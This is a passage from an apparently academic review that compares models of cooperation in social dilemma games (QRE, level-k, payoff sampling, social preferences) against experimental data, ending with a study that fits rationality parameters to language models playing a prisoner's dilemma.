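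The table summarises the predictions for the donation game, except in the group-size column, which refers to linear public goods games. "Level-k" includes cognitive hierarchy models, and neither type has quantal errors here.

| Explanation | Higher b, same c | Can most people cooperate? | Larger group, same m | All payoffs multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRE, selfish players | No change | No | No change | Falls at fixed λ |
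| QRE with altruism | Rises | Yes | Rises | Depends on the mix of people |
| Charness and Rabin | Rises | Yes | Rises | No change |
| Fehr and Schmidt | Rises among optimists | Yes | No change | No change |
| Translucent players | Rises | Yes | Rises | No change |
| Cooperative equilibrium | Rises once b is above 2c | Yes | Rises | No change |
| Level-k | No change | No | No change | No change |
| Payoff sampling | Rises in steps, then stops | No | Rises, up to one half | No change |
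| Experiments | Rises | Yes, in some games | Mixed | Little change, on thin evidence |

### A contest over common resources

*Stable Sampling Equilibrium in Common Pool Resource Games* (2015) tests payoff sampling against QRE with selfish players. In these games, each player decides how much of a shared resource to extract, and heavier extraction leaves less for everyone. The data come from two experiments. In one, 230 students played in groups of five, each extracting 1 to 8 units. Extracting 8 was always best for the individual, while extracting 1 was best for the group. In the other, 56 people played in groups of eight, each extracting 0 to 10 units, and the Nash equilibrium was to extract 8.

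With more than two players, trying each action once can be enough to sustain cooperation. In the study's three-player public goods game, each unit contributed pays everyone two thirds of a unit. A player who tries contributing when one other player also contributes gets 4/3, more than the 1 she gets from keeping her unit when nobody contributes. Universal defection is therefore unstable, and contributions settle at about 28 percent.

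The study measures each model's squared error in predicting how often people chose each level of extraction:

| Data | QRE | Payoff sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of five, λ = 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.0111 |
| Groups of eight, λ = 18.2 | 0.0091 | 0.0105 |
| Both together, λ = 0.09 | 0.0784 | 0.0216 |

QRE fits better when each game has its own λ, and payoff sampling fits better when both games share one λ. The study treats the two-hundredfold difference in λ as a sign that the parameter does not measure rationality, but much of the difference probably comes from the units of the payoffs. If everyone plays the Nash equilibrium, each player earns 320 in the first game's units and 0.66 in the second's. With payoffs as small as the second game's, λ = 0.09 makes choices almost random, so QRE could hardly have fit better than sampling when the games shared one λ. A fairer test would first convert the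 payoffs to a common unit. Payoff sampling has the advantage of not needing this conversion, because it depends only on which payoff is larger.

A group-by-group comparison with λ = 0.09 for every group shows no overall difference between QRE and sampling (p = 0.56). QRE does better in the 46 groups of five, and sampling does better in the seven groups of eight. The groups of five give good evidence that costlier mistakes are rarer. Students chose the most costly action 6 percent of the time and the best one 19 percent, and the rates in between rose fairly steadily. A level-k model without quantal errors predicts that all the dominated actions are equally common.

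Colombian villagers who managed common resources in daily life also played the five-player game, and they chose the group's best action more than twice as often as the students. The best-fitting λ for them is zero, which would imply a complete lack of rationality, but a model with selfish players can represent restraint only as noise. The study sensibly attributes their choices to social preferences or norms of restraint instead.

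### Comparisons over many games

In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) compared QRE with level-k, cognitive hierarchy and related models on 13,863 choices in 142 games from ten earlier studies. They repeatedly fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and tested it on the rest. QRE predicted better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy in five of the data sets but worse on the pooled data. Models that combined quantal errors with limited reasoning usually predicted best.

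On the pooled data, a cognitive hierarchy model without quantal errors made the test choices about 10⁹⁰ times as probable as random guessing did. A two-parameter version with quantal errors raised this ratio to 10¹¹⁰, and the best variant, with seven parameters, raised it to 10¹¹³. These ratios are so large because each is a product over many choices. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the two-parameter model, with λ = 0.20 when payoffs are measured in cents and an average of 1.12 steps of reasoning, which implies that about a third of people are level-0 players.

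For the prisoner's dilemmas of Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, this recommended model predicts 16 percent cooperation at every reward, below all four observed rates. In the model, half of the level-0 players cooperate, and almost nobody else makes a mistake that costs a dollar or more. The parameters come from games with smaller stakes, so a lower λ might be more suitable. But if players are selfish and level-0 players choose at random, no λ can produce a cooperation rate above one half.

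The model's prediction depends heavily on its assumption about level-0 players. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) look for better rules than random choice. If level-0 players picked the action that could lead to the highest total payoff, all of them would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and the model would predict at least 33 percent cooperation. That rule would reintroduce a concern for the group as an assumption about level-0 behavior.

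For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 computer-generated games with two players and two actions. They scored each theory on a scale from 0 percent (random guessing) to 100 percent (a neural network trained on the same data). Nash equilibrium scored 24 percent. A model with one step of reasoning, quantal errors and risk aversion scored 82 percent. When they let a neural network set the noise and the depth of reasoning separately for each game, the score rose to 97 percent.

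Most of that improvement came from letting the noise in people's own choices vary between games, which is further evidence against a single λ. Zhu and colleagues attribute the variation to complexity. They built an index of complexity from features of the payoffs. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain when the index was higher, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

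These high average scores are weak evidence about why people choose dominated cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma is one of the 144 types of game from which Zhu and colleagues drew their sample. If one game in 140 were a prisoner's dilemma, missing its cooperation rate by 30 percentage points would add only 0.0006 to the average squared error, the same amount as missing the rate in every game by 2.5 points. An action can also be dominated without helping anyone, so a model may correctly predict that people generally avoid dominated actions but fail when such an action benefits a partner.

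Flexible noise can also account for choices that are actually generous. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, inequality between the players' payoffs is one of the features that predict noise. Unequal payoffs may make a game harder to think about, but people may also care about the inequality itself. The model assumes that players value only their own payoffs, so it can represent that concern only as noise or as a different depth of reasoning. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to fit models with and without social preferences to the dilemmas alone.

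The same difficulty arises when researchers fit λ to the choices of language models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had seven models play a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The models could exchange messages before each choice and did not know when the game would end. Among valid responses, cooperation ranged from 89 to 95 percent across blocks of rounds, yet the estimated λ was 0.00 for all six models with usable data. This is probably because the assumed payoffs mostly favoured defection, so QRE came closest to the data by predicting 50 percent cooperation. Pechon-Elkins and Chun retracted an earlier estimate of 1.10 for the seventh model, Kimi K2, because 78 percent of its responses were empty and their software had recorded these as defections. They also caution that λ depends on the payoff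 scale, on the assumed payoffs and beliefs, and on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They therefore do not treat it as a measure of rationality or compare it with human estimates.
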